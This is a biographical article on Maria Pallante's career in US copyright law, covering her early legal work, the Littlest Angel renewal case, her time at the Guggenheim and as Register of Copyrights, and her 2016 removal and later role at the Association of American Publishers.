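# Maria Pallante: from Register of Copyrights to head of the Association of American Publishers

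## What did Pallante do before she led the Copyright Office?

Before 2011, the American copyright lawyer Maria A. Pallante worked for two writers' organisations, spent eight years as a lawyer for the Guggenheim museums, and served twice on the staff of the US Copyright Office. She was Register of Copyrights from 2011 to 2016, which made her the director of the Copyright Office and Congress's main adviser on copyright law. In January 2017 she became president and chief executive of the Association of American Publishers (AAP), which represents US book, journal and education publishers in courts, Congress and agencies. She still held that post in late November 2026.

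### Copyright and its office

Copyright protects original works such as books, music, photographs and films. It covers an author's expression but not facts or ideas. For example, *The Littlest Angel*, the Christmas story behind Pallante's first copyright brief, is about a small boy who is unhappy in heaven. Anyone may write a story about that idea, but nobody may reprint the book without the owner's permission while the copyright lasts.

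US law gives a copyright owner exclusive rights over certain uses of a work. The main ones are copying the work, distributing it, performing or displaying it in public, and making derivative works from it, such as a translation or a film. The owner can split these rights up, for example by selling the book rights to one company and the film rights to another.

All of them are subject to exceptions and limitations, the rules that let other people use a protected work without permission. The broadest is fair use, which courts decide by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Because judges do this case by case, users often cannot be sure beforehand whether a use is fair. A compulsory licence instead lets others use a work on set terms, whether or not the owner agrees. In her 2022 Brace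 Lecture, *The Art and Innovation of Exclusive Rights*, Pallante correctly observed that without rights there would be nothing to make exceptions to, but this does not settle how wide the exceptions should be.

The Copyright Office registers claims to copyright, records transfers of ownership and administers certain compulsory licences. It has been part of the Library of Congress since 1870 and is separate from the Patent and Trademark Office, as IP-Watch's *Maria Pallante Named Head of US Copyright Office* (2011) reported. Before then, clerks of federal district courts recorded the claims. Millions of books, songs and films have entered the Library's collection through copyright registration, according to the Library of Congress's *Pallante Appointed 12th Register of Copyrights* (2011).

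Under the U.S. Code's chapter *The Copyright Office*, as it stood throughout Pallante's time there, the Librarian of Congress appointed the Register, who worked under the Librarian's "general direction and supervision". The Register had no fixed term and did not need Senate confirmation. The same section, which OpenJurist's *17 USC 701* reproduces, also required the Register to advise Congress directly on national and international copyright issues. Pallante once joked about the Office's odd position in a talk at Columbia Law School, *Orphan Works, Extended Collective Licensing and Other Current Issues*: "as far as we know, we are in the legislative branch".

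### Writers' groups and a misfiled renewal

Pallante earned a bachelor's degree in history at Misericordia University and graduated from George Washington University Law School in 1990. She clerked for G. Marvin Bober in the appellate division of the US Department of Labor, working on administrative law. She then practised briefly at Lichtman, Trister, Singer and Ross, a Washington law firm and literary agency.

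Pallante was assistant director of the Authors Guild from 1991 to 1993 and executive director of the National Writers Union from 1993 to 1995. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Maria A. Pallante, 2011–2016*, she worked on copyright policy, transactions, litigation and freedom of expression in both jobs. She also testified to Congress on the Copyright Reform Act in 1993 and joined an advisory committee on registration and deposit that the Librarian of Congress had set up.

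Pallante's first copyright brief dates from 1991, when she was staff attorney for the Authors League, which joined the Authors Guild with the Dramatists Guild. It concerned a renewal rule that has since lapsed. Under the Copyright Act of 1909, protection was split into two terms. The first lasted 28 years, and to get the second, someone had to register a renewal claim with the Copyright Office during the last year of the first. Otherwise the work entered the public domain, where anyone may use it for free. Congress gave works from 1978 onwards a single term, but older works still needed renewal. The Office's practice manual, *Compendium II* (1984), stated that staff had no discretion to extend the time limit.

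Who made the claim also mattered. A living author could renew the copyright. If the author had died, the right passed to the widow or widower and the children, and an executor could claim it only if there were none of these, according to the help page *Copyright renewal registrations*.

Charles Tazewell published *The Littlest Angel* in 1946, so its first copyright term ended in 1974. Tazewell had died, and his executor applied for the renewal but mistakenly put his own name on the form instead of that of Tazewell's widow, Louise. The error came to light some 45 years after publication, when the story was about to become a television special. A strict reading of the rule left Louise with nothing, because the executor had no right to renew, she had not filed, and the deadline was long past.

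Pallante had to persuade the Office that the family had met the requirement, if imperfectly. She argued that the executor's registration had served the purpose of renewal by putting the public on notice that the story had an owner who did not mean to give it away. To forfeit the copyright over the name on the form, she argued, would be "a tyranny of words". She also relied on constructive trust, a doctrine that lets a court treat someone holding title to property that in fairness belongs to another person as that person's trustee. On that view, the executor's renewal was valid, and he held it for Mrs Tazewell.

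The Office agreed and allowed the League to correct the application. In the Office's letter, Dorothy Schrader accepted the League's reading of an earlier court case, *Bartok v. Boosey & Hawkes*, as removing any doubt about a renewal filed in good faith in the wrong name. She concluded that a valid renewal existed and that Louise Tazewell owned it.

This concession went further than *Compendium II*, which already let staff correct a smaller mistake. If a widow had applied in time but called herself "executrix", the Office would ask her for a new form even after the deadline. She was the right person to apply, but Tazewell's executor was not, and his registration had stood for about seventeen years.

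The answer was worth a good deal of money. In 1991 the law protected a 1946 work with a valid renewal for 75 years, through the end of 2021. Mrs Tazewell therefore stood to control the book for thirty more years. It was a bestseller that publishers had translated into many languages and Lester Osterman had turned into a musical. If the petition had failed, any publisher could have reprinted the book and any producer could have filmed it without paying her.

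Pallante told this story herself three decades later, though her footnotes quote both the petition and the reply. She joked that her rhetoric must have impressed the Office, but the quoted part of the reply suggests that the case law persuaded it.

Pallante then took her first job at the Copyright Office, as a policy adviser in 1996 and 1997. Marybeth Peters was Register at the time, and *A Conversation with Maria Pallante* (Gan, 2023) describes her as Pallante's close friend and colleague.

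### The Guggenheim

From 1999 to 2007, Pallante was intellectual property counsel and head of licensing for the Solomon R. Guggenheim Foundation in New York. An international museum group needs such a lawyer partly because much of what it shows and prints involves other people's rights. Buying a painting does not normally include buying its copyright, so a museum that wants to put a modern picture on a poster may need permission from the artist or the artist's estate. Borrowed works come with contracts from their lenders. The museum also manages its own intellectual property, above all its name, which it protects as a trademark.

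When *The Keepers of New York's Treasures* (Jones, 2006) profiled Pallante for a lawyers' magazine, the foundation had five art institutions in four countries. Pallante recalled that at the opening of *RUSSIA!*, a large exhibition of Russian art, she could think only of which painting had been slow to clear customs and which lender's contract "took forever to negotiate". She was proudest of the standard contracts and intellectual property policies she had put in place. By then, internet art was raising legal questions that those contracts had to be updated to address.

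On the business side, she managed the Licensing and Quality Review Committee, which advised on which companies could sell products under the Guggenheim name. One was DesignTex, a textile manufacturer that designed two lines of its own, sold them under the museum's name and paid a royalty towards the foundation's educational work. Pallante also handled requests to film at the Frank Lloyd Wright building on Fifth Avenue, itself a trademark. The test was whether the result would be a "good association" for the museum. An Audi commercial met that test, but commercials for beer and expensive Italian women's underwear did not.

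GW Law's *Maria A. Pallante* adds that she advised on contemporary art exhibitions, publications and governance. There is little other record of the licensing work. Jones's profile is friendly and gives no royalty totals or contract terms, so it is hard to judge how much money the programme made or how much of its growth was due to Pallante.

Her work on orphan works is much better documented. These are copyrighted works whose owners nobody can identify or find. Museums and archives hold many of them, including letters and family photographs, and risk being sued if they publish one and its owner appears. In a report to Congress, the Copyright Office had proposed that a user who had searched diligently and in good faith would owe an owner who later appeared only "reasonable compensation", and that a non-commercial user who promptly stopped using the work would owe nothing.

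Pallante testified on the plan at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March 2006, with the endorsement of 18 cultural and educational organisations, and again before a Senate subcommittee in April. She supported the plan but wanted it to go further. In her April testimony, *Statement of Maria Pallante* (2006), she said that museums would have preferred a clear exemption but could accept "reasonable compensation" if owners had to prove the market value of their work and Congress made clear that the right sum might be zero. For example, she argued that if a book contained fifty orphaned snapshots from a family album alongside photographs by Ansel Adams, the fee for the Adams photographs should not affect the price of the snapshots.

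Pallante disagreed most sharply with the Office over museum books. The Office's report treated a museum that sold books as acting like a publisher, which would have to pay. Pallante answered that museums sell catalogues to cover their costs, just as they charge admission, and that existing law let charities charge for certain performances without treating those performances as commercial. She also wanted tight limits on injunctions, so that an owner who turned up late could claim payment for a photograph but could not stop the book or film that contained it.

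David Trust, speaking for 33,000 professional photographers, told the House hearing that the plan would ruin people like his members. Photographs easily lose their credit lines and so look like orphan works. Most photographers earned under $35,000 a year, and none of them could sensibly pay a lawyer hundreds of dollars an hour to recover one modest fee, so a user who refused to pay had little to fear. Trust asked for a small-claims procedure. Pallante acknowledged the problem but argued that Congress could deal with it without dismantling the wider reform. Trust seems to have had the stronger argument on this point, because her amendments would have further reduced the sums at stake without making them easier to collect.

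After the House hearing, the subcommittee invited four groups to negotiate a bill's text in private. Pallante's *Orphan Works Update* (2006), a message to museum colleagues, lists them: the Copyright Office, the AAP with its film and recording allies, the photographers, and the "cultural heritage group", for which she was one of five negotiators. She represented users in negotiations with the office she would later run and the trade association she would later lead. The contrast with her later jobs is easy to exaggerate, because she was acting for an employer and the publishers' witness at the hearing also backed most of the Office's plan. But she had argued publicly and in detail for a broad new limit on what copyright owners could recover. No orphan works bill became law in that Congress or the next.

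### Return to the Copyright Office

Pallante returned to the Copyright Office in 2007 as deputy general counsel. (IP-Watch dated her arrival to 2008, but the official biographies give 2007.) From 2008 to 2010 she was associate register for policy and international affairs, a senior post under Peters in the part of the Office that advises the government on legislation and treaties.

Peters retired on 31 December 2010, after 16 years as Register. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Librarian of Congress Names Acting Register of Copyrights* (2010) announced that James Billington, the Librarian of Congress, had appointed Pallante acting Register from 1 January 2011 until he could fill the post permanently. He later chose her for the permanent post, and on 1 June 2011 she became the twelfth Register of Copyrights, with a staff of about 500.

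Groups representing rights holders and groups speaking for the public interest both welcomed the choice, and Billington had addressed the concerns of each. Slaw's *Maria Pallante Appointed Register of Copyrights in U.S.* quotes him on the challenge of protecting authors' interests online and of "achieving meaningful exceptions and limitations that serve the public interest". BMI, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, repeated his remark about authors in its own notice, *Maria Pallante Named Register of Copyrights* (2011), but left out the part about exceptions.

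## What did she do and argue as Register of Copyrights?

In October 2011, four months into the permanent job, Pallante published a list of seventeen priorities and ten special projects for the Copyright Office. Her best-known statement of policy was a lecture at Columbia Law School on 4 March 2013. Columbia Law School (2013) reported that more than a hundred students, academics and professionals attended. In the published version, *The Next Great Copyright Act* (2013), she asked Congress to rewrite copyright law as a whole instead of amending it piecemeal.

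### The Next Great Copyright Act

The main US copyright statute dates from 1976. Congress had spent two decades negotiating it, and Barbara Ringer, the Register who saw it through, later called it "a good 1950 copyright law". Congress last made large changes in 1998, when it lengthened the copyright term and passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which set rules for online services and digital locks. After that, it mostly made small fixes.

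Pallante thought that repairs to the Copyright Act no longer worked, partly because the problems were connected. Internet radio services complained about the royalties they paid for playing recordings, but ordinary radio stations paid the owners of those recordings nothing, so Congress could not sensibly fix one without looking at the other. The repairs had also made the law unreadable, and it had grown from 57 pages to 280 while the internet was bringing far more people under it. Judges were asking Congress for help too. One federal appeals court had struggled to decide when a streamed video becomes a "public performance" and said it would welcome an answer from Congress.

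Her boldest proposal concerned the copyright term, which usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. She suggested that owners might have to register a continuing interest in a work to keep it out of the public domain for the last twenty of those years. This would have revived a form of the renewal rule under which Louise Tazewell nearly lost *The Littlest Angel*. It could have put many works in the public domain earlier, because owners had renewed only 7% of the books registered in 1931–32. (A later Stanford study of books from 1923 to 1963 put the figure at about 31%.) Pallante saw no serious obstacle in the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which requires only life plus fifty. She also noted that seventeen US trade agreements contained the longer term, but did not explain how her idea would fit with them.

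Pallante set out arguments for and against allowing digital resale but did not take a side. Under the first sale doctrine, anyone who buys a printed book may sell it or give it away without asking the copyright owner. Sending someone an e-book makes a new copy, so the doctrine does not easily apply, and in 2001 the Office had advised Congress against extending it. Pallante pointed out that a used digital copy is as good as a new one and competes directly with it. But she also noted that software might be able to delete the seller's copy, and that Congress might not want a law under which "everything is licensed and nothing is owned".

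Section 108 of the Copyright Act lets libraries make certain copies, for instance to preserve a damaged book. Congress wrote it in the photocopier era, and Pallante wanted it updated, along with the exception for readers who are blind or cannot use print. She argued that fair use was too uncertain a substitute because a library with a million books needs a rule. She even suggested that the law might allow some library and educational uses unless the copyright owner objected, which would reverse the usual requirement to ask first.

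Other proposals favoured copyright owners. She wanted radio stations to pay for the recordings they played, and she wanted prosecutors to be able to charge large-scale illegal streaming as a felony, as they already could with illegal copying. She also wanted to keep statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss, but give judges more guidance on very large awards against individuals.

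Pallante said that Congress would have to define the public interest itself, since no single group could speak for it. She noted that many advocacy groups had ties to special interests, including through their funding. She considered authors central to the public interest, "not a counterweight" to it. She relied on a Supreme Court opinion which held that copyright's immediate effect is to pay authors fairly and its ultimate aim is to encourage creative work for the public's benefit.

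That argument is strong for books not yet written, because readers gain if the prospect of payment persuades someone to write them. It is weaker for a book whose author died sixty years ago, because further protection burdens readers and can no longer encourage the author. Her proposal on copyright term dealt with this case, so she seems to have seen the principle's limits.

Reactions were mostly cautious or friendly. In his *Statement on Register of Copyrights, Maria Pallante, Testimony* (2013), David Israelite, head of the music publishers' association, applauded her challenge to Congress. Techdirt, a technology blog often critical of copyright owners, found some of the lecture good and some troubling, and guessed that a new law might take a decade or more.

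### The congressional review

Pallante presented her case to a House subcommittee on 20 March 2013. She was the only witness, according to Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for internet users. Her written statement, *The Register's Call for Updates to U.S. Copyright Law* (2013), condensed the lecture and kept its proposal on copyright term. Five weeks later Bob Goodlatte, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, announced a full review of copyright law. The review included twenty hearings and a hundred witnesses. Pallante was both the first and the hundredth, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Register of Copyrights to Testify at April 29 House Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2015).

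By that last appearance she had become more selective. In *The Register's Perspective on Copyright Review* (2015), she told the committee that it could already legislate on issues including music licensing, small claims, illegal streaming, library exceptions and orphan works. She wanted more study of the DMCA's system for removing infringing material from websites. She would leave fair use to the courts. Copyright term and digital resale, two of the most striking subjects of her lecture, were now among the issues she had "not prioritized" for legislation or study.

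Congress did not pass a great copyright act. In December 2016, after Pallante had left, Goodlatte and John Conyers, the House Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, published their first proposal, which concerned the Copyright Office. They planned to continue one subject at a time wherever agreement looked possible, according to the committee's *Goodlatte & Conyers Release First Policy Proposal of Copyright Review* (2016). Congress went back to amending the law piecemeal, and the 1976 Act was still in force on its fiftieth anniversary. Pallante influenced the law mainly through narrower studies that her staff wrote for Congress.

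### Small claims

Until 2022, anyone who wanted to sue over a copyright had to go to federal court, where a lawyer could easily cost more than the claim was worth. The photographer David Trust complained about this at the 2006 hearing where Pallante spoke for museums. The House held a separate hearing on small claims that year, so Pallante did not originate the idea of a cheaper tribunal.

In October 2011 Lamar Smith, then chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Pallante asking for a study. Her staff issued four calls for comments and held four days of hearings. In September 2013 she recommended a voluntary tribunal inside the Copyright Office for claims of up to $30,000, and attached a draft bill. In December 2016 Smith and Judy Chu, a California Democrat, announced a bill modelled on the Office's recommendations, as Copyhype (2016) reported. Congress passed the Copyright Alternative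 in Small-Claims Enforcement (CASE) Act in December 2020, and the Copyright Claims Board opened in June 2022.

The board works much as Pallante had proposed. It conducts proceedings online and can award up to $30,000, but it cannot order anyone to stop infringing unless that person agrees. People facing a claim have sixty days to opt out. If they do, the claimant can still go to federal court. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026), the 2013 draft bill "became the basis for the CASE Act".

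Claimants filed 1,920 claims between June 2022 and March 2026, according to the Copyright Claims Board's *CCB Statistics and FAQs April 2026* (2026). Pictures and other visual works accounted for 36% of them, and two-thirds of the claimants were individuals without a lawyer. These were the main outcomes:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Dismissed at the initial legal check | 787 |
| Dismissed because the claimant filed no valid proof of serving the papers | 272 |
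| Respondent opted out | 168 |
| Settled | 155 |
| Withdrawn, with no word on whether the parties had settled | 154 |
| Decided after a contest | 25 |
| Decided by default | 22 |

More than half of all claims failed before the other side had to answer. Critics objected in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Raises Concerns About the Effectiveness of the Copyright Claims Board* that the government had spent millions of dollars on a body that paid out barely $75,000 in two years. They blamed the complexity of copyright law and doubted that changes to the board would help much. The Office replied in its report that demand was growing and that the board also prompted private settlements and licences. But the Office too asked Congress to simplify the procedure.

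*Assessing the Copyright Small Claims Board After Two Years* recounts that opponents had also feared the board would trap unwary defendants. Nearly half of the decisions have come by default, which gives that fear some support, though 22 cases in almost four years is a small number. In contested cases, the two sides have won about equally often, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Report* (2026). The board has given people without lawyers a place to bring their disputes, but it has resolved few of them so far.

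### Music licensing

A recorded song usually involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Since the piano-roll era, a compulsory licence has let companies reproduce compositions at a government-set rate, but they had to license each song separately. This worked better for a record company releasing an album than for a streaming service that needed millions of songs. Federal copyright did not cover recordings made before 1972.

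In a February 2015 report, Pallante recommended simpler collective licensing, more room for copyright owners to negotiate their own prices, and similar rules for competing kinds of music service. She also renewed her call for radio stations to pay for the recordings they play, and asked Congress to bring older recordings under federal copyright law. She told the House that the streaming service Pandora and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA had praised parts of the report.

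The Music Modernization Act of 2018 did some of this. It created a blanket licence that lets a digital service use all the compositions it needs, and a new collective to distribute the money. It also gave older recordings federal protection, though not full copyright. Radio stations still do not have to pay for recordings. In May 2026 the current Register, Shira Perlmutter, again asked Congress to make them pay, in the *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026).

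Pallante later said that her office's studies were the basis of both the music law and the small claims law. She is right about the small claims law, which Congress built on her draft, keeping its main features. Her claim about the music law is partly right. Perlmutter also traces the 2018 Act to the 2015 study, but adds that Congress and the Office worked on it with interested parties for three more years. Congress had also considered the Act's central idea, a blanket licence for digital music, in 2006, as Pallante herself mentioned at Columbia.

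### Orphan works and the right of "making available"

Two other large studies did not lead to new laws. The first, in June 2015, returned to orphan works, which Pallante had dealt with at the Guggenheim. She again favoured limiting what a user would owe after a diligent search for the owner, much like a bill the Senate had passed in 2008. She argued that fair use could not settle the matter because it did not specify how hard a filmmaker had to look or provide a way to pay an owner who turned up.

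The same study dealt with mass digitization, in which a library scans thousands or millions of books. Even if the library is willing to pay, finding and asking every copyright owner can cost more than the project is worth. Courts had allowed scanning for some purposes, such as word searches, but not for putting whole books online. Pallante proposed a trial of extended collective licensing, in which an organisation representing copyright owners negotiates one licence that also covers non-members unless they opt out. In 2017 the Office told Congress that the interested groups disagreed too much for legislation on the trial. Congress did not enact the orphan works plan either.

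The second study, in February 2016, addressed the narrower question of whether someone infringes copyright by putting a song in a folder that strangers can copy from, if nobody can prove that a stranger did so. Two 1996 treaties require the United States to give owners control over "making available" their works online, but the Copyright Act has no right with that name. Some American judges had treated offering a work for copying as a form of distribution, while others had required proof that a copy changed hands.

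Melvin Watt, a Democratic congressman, had asked the Office to look into this. Pallante concluded that the existing exclusive rights, read together, already covered making available, so Congress did not need to change the law. She hoped the report would guide the courts, but it did not end the disagreement. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), a federal appeals court in California still required "actual dissemination" of a copy to find a violation of the distribution right.

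### Running the Office

In December 2014 Pallante issued a new edition of the Compendium, the practice manual that had governed the Tazewell renewal. It was the first full revision in more than two decades, and it updated the registration rules for websites and other digital material. It also stated that the Office would not register a photograph taken by a monkey, since only people can be authors.

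She published a five-year strategic plan in December 2015 and a provisional plan for new computer systems, with costs, in February 2016. The Office had 411 staff positions for that year, down from 439 the year before. It depended on the Library of Congress for its technology, and Pallante was by then campaigning for the Office to have more independence from the Library.

### "For the author first"

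In a 2012 interview, Pallante said, "Copyright is for the author first and the nation second." Critics, including writers at Techdirt, objected that this was backwards. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", which makes the author's reward a means to a public end.

The critics had the better reading of the clause, and Pallante's later statements moved closer to it. In the Columbia lecture, she no longer ranked the interests of authors and the public, but said they were intertwined. By April 2015 she was telling Congress that the public was copyright's "ultimate beneficiary" and that authors' rights "largely" coincided with its interests. She still thought lawmakers overlooked individual authors, whose interests she distinguished from those of companies.

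Some librarians distrusted her plans for section 108. James Neal, who ran Columbia University's libraries, told the House in 2014 that the existing exception and fair use worked well together and needed no amendment. Libraries had been winning in court, and a detailed new exception might have encouraged judges to read fair use more narrowly. Pallante answered that section 108 expressly preserves fair use and that small libraries without lawyers needed clearer rules. Her answer was reasonable, but large research libraries had little to gain from amending the law.

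Pallante became more widely known through a dispute over phone unlocking. The DMCA forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted material, including phone software, but every three years the Register recommends temporary exemptions. In 2012 Pallante declined to recommend one for unlocking newly bought phones for use with another carrier. She reasoned that customers could already buy unlocked phones and that supporters of the exemption had not supplied enough evidence. The White House came out for legal unlocking, and the Library issued a response on the day of her Columbia lecture. Congress restored the exemption in 2014. Patrick Leahy, a senator who sponsored one of the bills, agreed that the Office had not received enough evidence, which suggests that the procedure was partly at fault. In 2015 Pallante asked Congress to make unopposed exemptions easier to renew.

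Public Knowledge made the broadest attack in September 2016. Its report, *Captured*, argued that staff moved back and forth between the Office and large copyright businesses, and that the Office had come to see the law as those businesses did. This description does not fully fit Pallante, who had come from a museum and had pressed the Office to do more for users, or her proposals on orphan works and copyright term. Critics had a stronger case on enforcement and new technology, where she usually sided with copyright owners.

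One example was the Stop Online Piracy Act, a 2011 House bill meant to cut off foreign websites devoted to infringement from American payments, advertising and users. Pallante testified for it, warning that the copyright system would eventually fail if Congress did not keep responding to online piracy. Opponents feared that the bill would block lawful speech and damage the internet's address system, and Congress shelved it in January 2012 after a large online protest. In her lecture a year later, Pallante accepted that any new measures must protect free expression, due process and the internet's technical integrity. The Office still supports the bill's aim, and Perlmutter wants courts to be able to order internet providers to block such sites, with safeguards.

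The other example was a 2016 plan by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates cable television. Most subscribers rented a set-top box from their cable company, and the FCC wanted to make those companies open their programming to rival boxes and apps. Pallante told members of Congress in August that the plan could let other businesses profit from programmes without a licence and ignore the terms on which studios had sold them, such as limits on advertising. Supporters replied that subscribers had already paid for the programmes, and that copyright does not let a studio choose the device on which they watch. Her concern about rivals selling their own advertising around the programmes had some merit, but many of the terms she wanted to protect came from private contracts rather than copyright law. The FCC cancelled its vote on a revised plan in late September and never adopted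 it.

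## Why was she removed in October 2016?

Carla Hayden became Librarian of Congress on 14 September 2016 and removed Pallante as Register five weeks later. She presented the move as a new assignment and did not complain about Pallante's work. The most likely reason is that Pallante had spent more than a year urging Congress to take the Copyright Office out of the Library. The evidence comes mainly from unnamed sources and from what Hayden did next.

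### The campaign for independence

At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in early 2015, the senior Democrat, John Conyers, asked Pallante for her views on the Office's future, according to Broadcast Law Blog (2015). In a March letter replying to Conyers (2015), she recommended an independent copyright agency with a head appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate.

Some of her reasons were practical. The Library controlled the Office's technology, staff numbers and pay, and it paid senior copyright officials much less than the Patent and Trademark Office paid theirs. An independent agency could set its own budget and spend its fees on copyright services. Pallante admitted that the cost was hard to estimate, but called it "surely manageable".

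She also saw a conflict of interest, because libraries take sides in copyright disputes and the Library of Congress had the final say over the Office's regulations. Pallante acknowledged that past Librarians had mostly left copyright policy to the Register, but nothing required the next one to do so.

Her constitutional argument concerned the Library's mix of executive work, such as registering copyrights, and research for Congress. When litigants challenged this arrangement, the Justice Department said the whole Library belonged to the executive branch, and recent court decisions agreed. Pallante pointed out that only the President could remove the Librarian, and warned that members of Congress might not like a president asserting full authority over their library.

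Pallante considered two other options. Congress could make the Register a presidential appointee but leave the Office in the Library. She thought this would be an improvement, but the Librarian would still be in charge, and the Register could not appoint officials such as the judges of a small claims tribunal. Congress could also move the Office to the Commerce Department, but then the administration could vet the Office's advice to Congress.

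Pallante told the House Judiciary Committee in April 2015 that independence was the best solution for the Copyright Office, according to the Copyright Alliance's *House Judiciary Committee Holds Last Copyright Review Hearing*. Re:Create (2015), a coalition that includes library and technology groups, replied in September that nobody had made the case for independence. The coalition agreed that the Office needed modernizing and hoped a new Librarian would do it.

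That same month, an outage took the online registration system down for about a week. In December, at the hearing published as the Committee on House Administration's *Improving Customer Service for the Copyright Community* (2016), Pallante said that central control of technology had "never worked well for the copyright community" and that the Library's support had been "hostile at times". She wanted the Office to have separate systems and technical staff who answered to the Register.

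David Mao, who had been Acting Librarian for nine weeks, told the committee that he shared the Office's concerns. He had a new chief information officer, a nearly complete technology plan and a schedule for fixing the known problems by 2018. Under his approach, each division would control its specialised systems and the Library would run the shared ones, which would avoid duplicate spending.

Joel Willemssen of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave evidence that helped both sides. The Library did not know how much it spent on technology, and its other divisions were not satisfied with its central technology office. The Library had not fully carried out any of the GAO's 31 recommendations. But the Copyright Office had proposed new systems without its own technology plan, partly because the Library had no plan for it to follow.

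Pallante had good evidence that the Library had served her Office badly, but less evidence that only independence would fix this, because a competent Librarian could correct many of the faults.

### From reassignment to resignation

On Friday 21 October 2016, Hayden phoned several members of Congress to say she was replacing the Register. Two sources told Billboard they had heard from Library employees that Pallante could not get into her computer that morning (report reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Personnel Changes at U.S. Copyright Office*). Managing IP's *Concern and confusion at the US Copyright Office* (2016) cites other Billboard sources who said that nobody had told Pallante about her new post before the announcement.

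Pallante's new post was senior adviser for digital strategy. The Library of Congress' *Librarian of Congress Makes Senior-Level Appointments* (2016) described the job as advising on digital collections, their copyright status and opportunities for licensing. Parker (2016), in *Congressional Proposal Seeks Autonomy Of Copyright Office*, wrote that she would reportedly have to leave her office, send a deputy librarian weekly reports and review the Library's retail operation. The Authors Guild noted that she would not manage anyone. The move was a demotion for Pallante, who had run an office of about 400 people.

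Pallante resigned on Monday 24 October. In her letter, which *US Copyright Office* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2016) reproduces in full, she told Hayden, "I do not accept the reassignment". She asked Hayden to restore her computer and email access, which confirms that she had lost it, so that she could archive records and remove family photographs. She did not discuss why she was removed, and she wished Hayden and the Library well. The next day the Library issued a revised announcement, and the original seemed to have disappeared from its website.

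Sources give different dates for her departure because three events fell close together. She stopped being Register on 21 October and submitted her resignation on 24 October, effective 29 October. Both "removed" and "resigned" are accurate, because Hayden removed her as Register and Pallante then resigned from the Library.

### The competing explanations

Hayden said that she wanted to make the Library's collections "as widely accessible as possible" and needed an expert in copyright and licensing to help. The Library did need this help, since a library cannot safely put its holdings online without knowing which are still under copyright. Pallante was well qualified, having done similar work for the Guggenheim. But this does not explain why Hayden gave her the job without asking her, or why the Library would cut off a new adviser's email.

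Pallante's campaign to make the Copyright Office independent of the Library explains her removal better. Observers who knew both institutions told Publishers Weekly that Hayden was probably "getting the Library's house in order". One said that Hayden could not be expected to lead the Office while her subordinate was pressing Congress to take it out of the Library. The law professor Annemarie Bridy, who said she had no inside information, also thought that Hayden was defending her organisation against "a fairly brazen internal challenge". In *Murder (or not) at the Library of Congress?*, Bridy sympathised with Pallante's frustration under the previous Librarian, James Billington, but saw no reason to expect the same problems under Hayden.

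*U.S. Copyright Office Is in Turmoil Amid a Firing and Lobbying Controversy* (Roberts, 2016) gives a more personal explanation from a person familiar with the matter. This source said that Hayden and Pallante had clashed, and that Pallante had suggested the Register was not subordinate to the Librarian. If she did, she was wrong about the law.

Hayden's next decisions fit this explanation. On 2 November she placed the Copyright Office under Mao, now her deputy, according to the Library of Congress' *Librarian of Congress Makes Senior-Level Appointments, Announces Office Structure* (2016). That month she also ordered all the Library's divisions to run their technology through its chief information officer, as she testified in the Committee on House Administration's *Oversight of the Library of Congress' Information Technology Management* (2017). Pallante had asked Congress for the opposite.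 But the GAO had criticised the Library's technology management long before Hayden arrived, so she had other reasons to centralise it.

Pallante had a reasonable defence. The law required her to advise Congress on copyright, and Conyers had asked for her opinion. Removing Registers for answering such questions candidly would set a bad precedent. But she had gone well beyond answering one question, and Hayden could hardly reorganise the Library with a division head who wanted her office to leave it.

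Others suspected a disagreement over copyright policy. Robert Levine, a writer critical of technology companies, wrote in Billboard that people saw Hayden as favouring "looser copyright laws" and that she had been president of the American Library Association. ARL (2016), which represents research libraries, said that libraries had had serious concerns about two of Pallante's priorities, orphan works legislation and reform of section 108.

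Hayden's choice of Karyn Temple Claggett as acting Register counts against this theory. Temple Claggett had been Pallante's head of policy and had earlier worked for the Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade body. A Librarian who wanted to weaken copyright would probably have chosen someone else.

The same appointment makes it hard to believe that Google or other technology companies arranged the removal, a theory that rests on motive and timing. IPWatchdog's *Maria Pallante fired as Register of Copyrights in Policy Power Grab* (2016) reported critics' suspicion that "tech giants" were trying to influence policy in the last months of the Obama administration. Roberts called the stories about Google "wild rumors", and one of Publishers Weekly's sources denied there was a plot to install a friendlier Register.

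### The failed licensing system

Another possible reason emerged in April 2017, when Techdirt published a confidential audit. Cable and satellite companies pay royalties under compulsory licences that the Copyright Office administers. In 2010, before Pallante became Register, the Office began building eLi, an electronic system to handle the paperwork. It abandoned the project in October 2016, the month of her removal.

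The accounting firm Kearney & Company wrote the audit for the Library's inspector general. It dates from January 2017, according to Government Executive's *Copyright Office Spent Millions on Flawed Computer System*. The auditors found that the Office had started with an approved budget of $1.1 million, spent more than $11.6 million and ended without a usable system. Managers did not keep the project's budget up to date, and nobody outside the project team had the authority to stop it.

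The Office also reported the project's progress badly. Passages in Techdirt's *Newly Leaked Documents Expose Stunning Waste And Incompetence At The Copyright Office* show that it rated the project "green", or on track, in 2011, 2013 and 2015, and "amber" in 2012, and gave no rating in 2010, 2014 or 2016. The auditors concluded that copyright executives had not disclosed the scale of the problems, so Congress and the Library's leaders could not act in time.

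Techdirt went further, writing that the Office had "lied" and that the project was a much more likely reason for Pallante's removal than any conspiracy. The quoted findings support the claim that the Office's reports were misleading, but they do not establish that anyone meant to deceive or that Hayden removed Pallante because of them.

The Library of Congress Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2017) spread the blame more widely. When eLi began, the Library let its divisions choose whether to follow its rules for developing computer systems, and it had no qualified chief information officer. Two of the three projects audited had lacked sound practices from the start. The inspector general also wanted closer supervision of another division's system for the Library's overseas offices. Three years later, that division had still not fully complied, according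 to the Library of Congress Office of Inspector General (2020).

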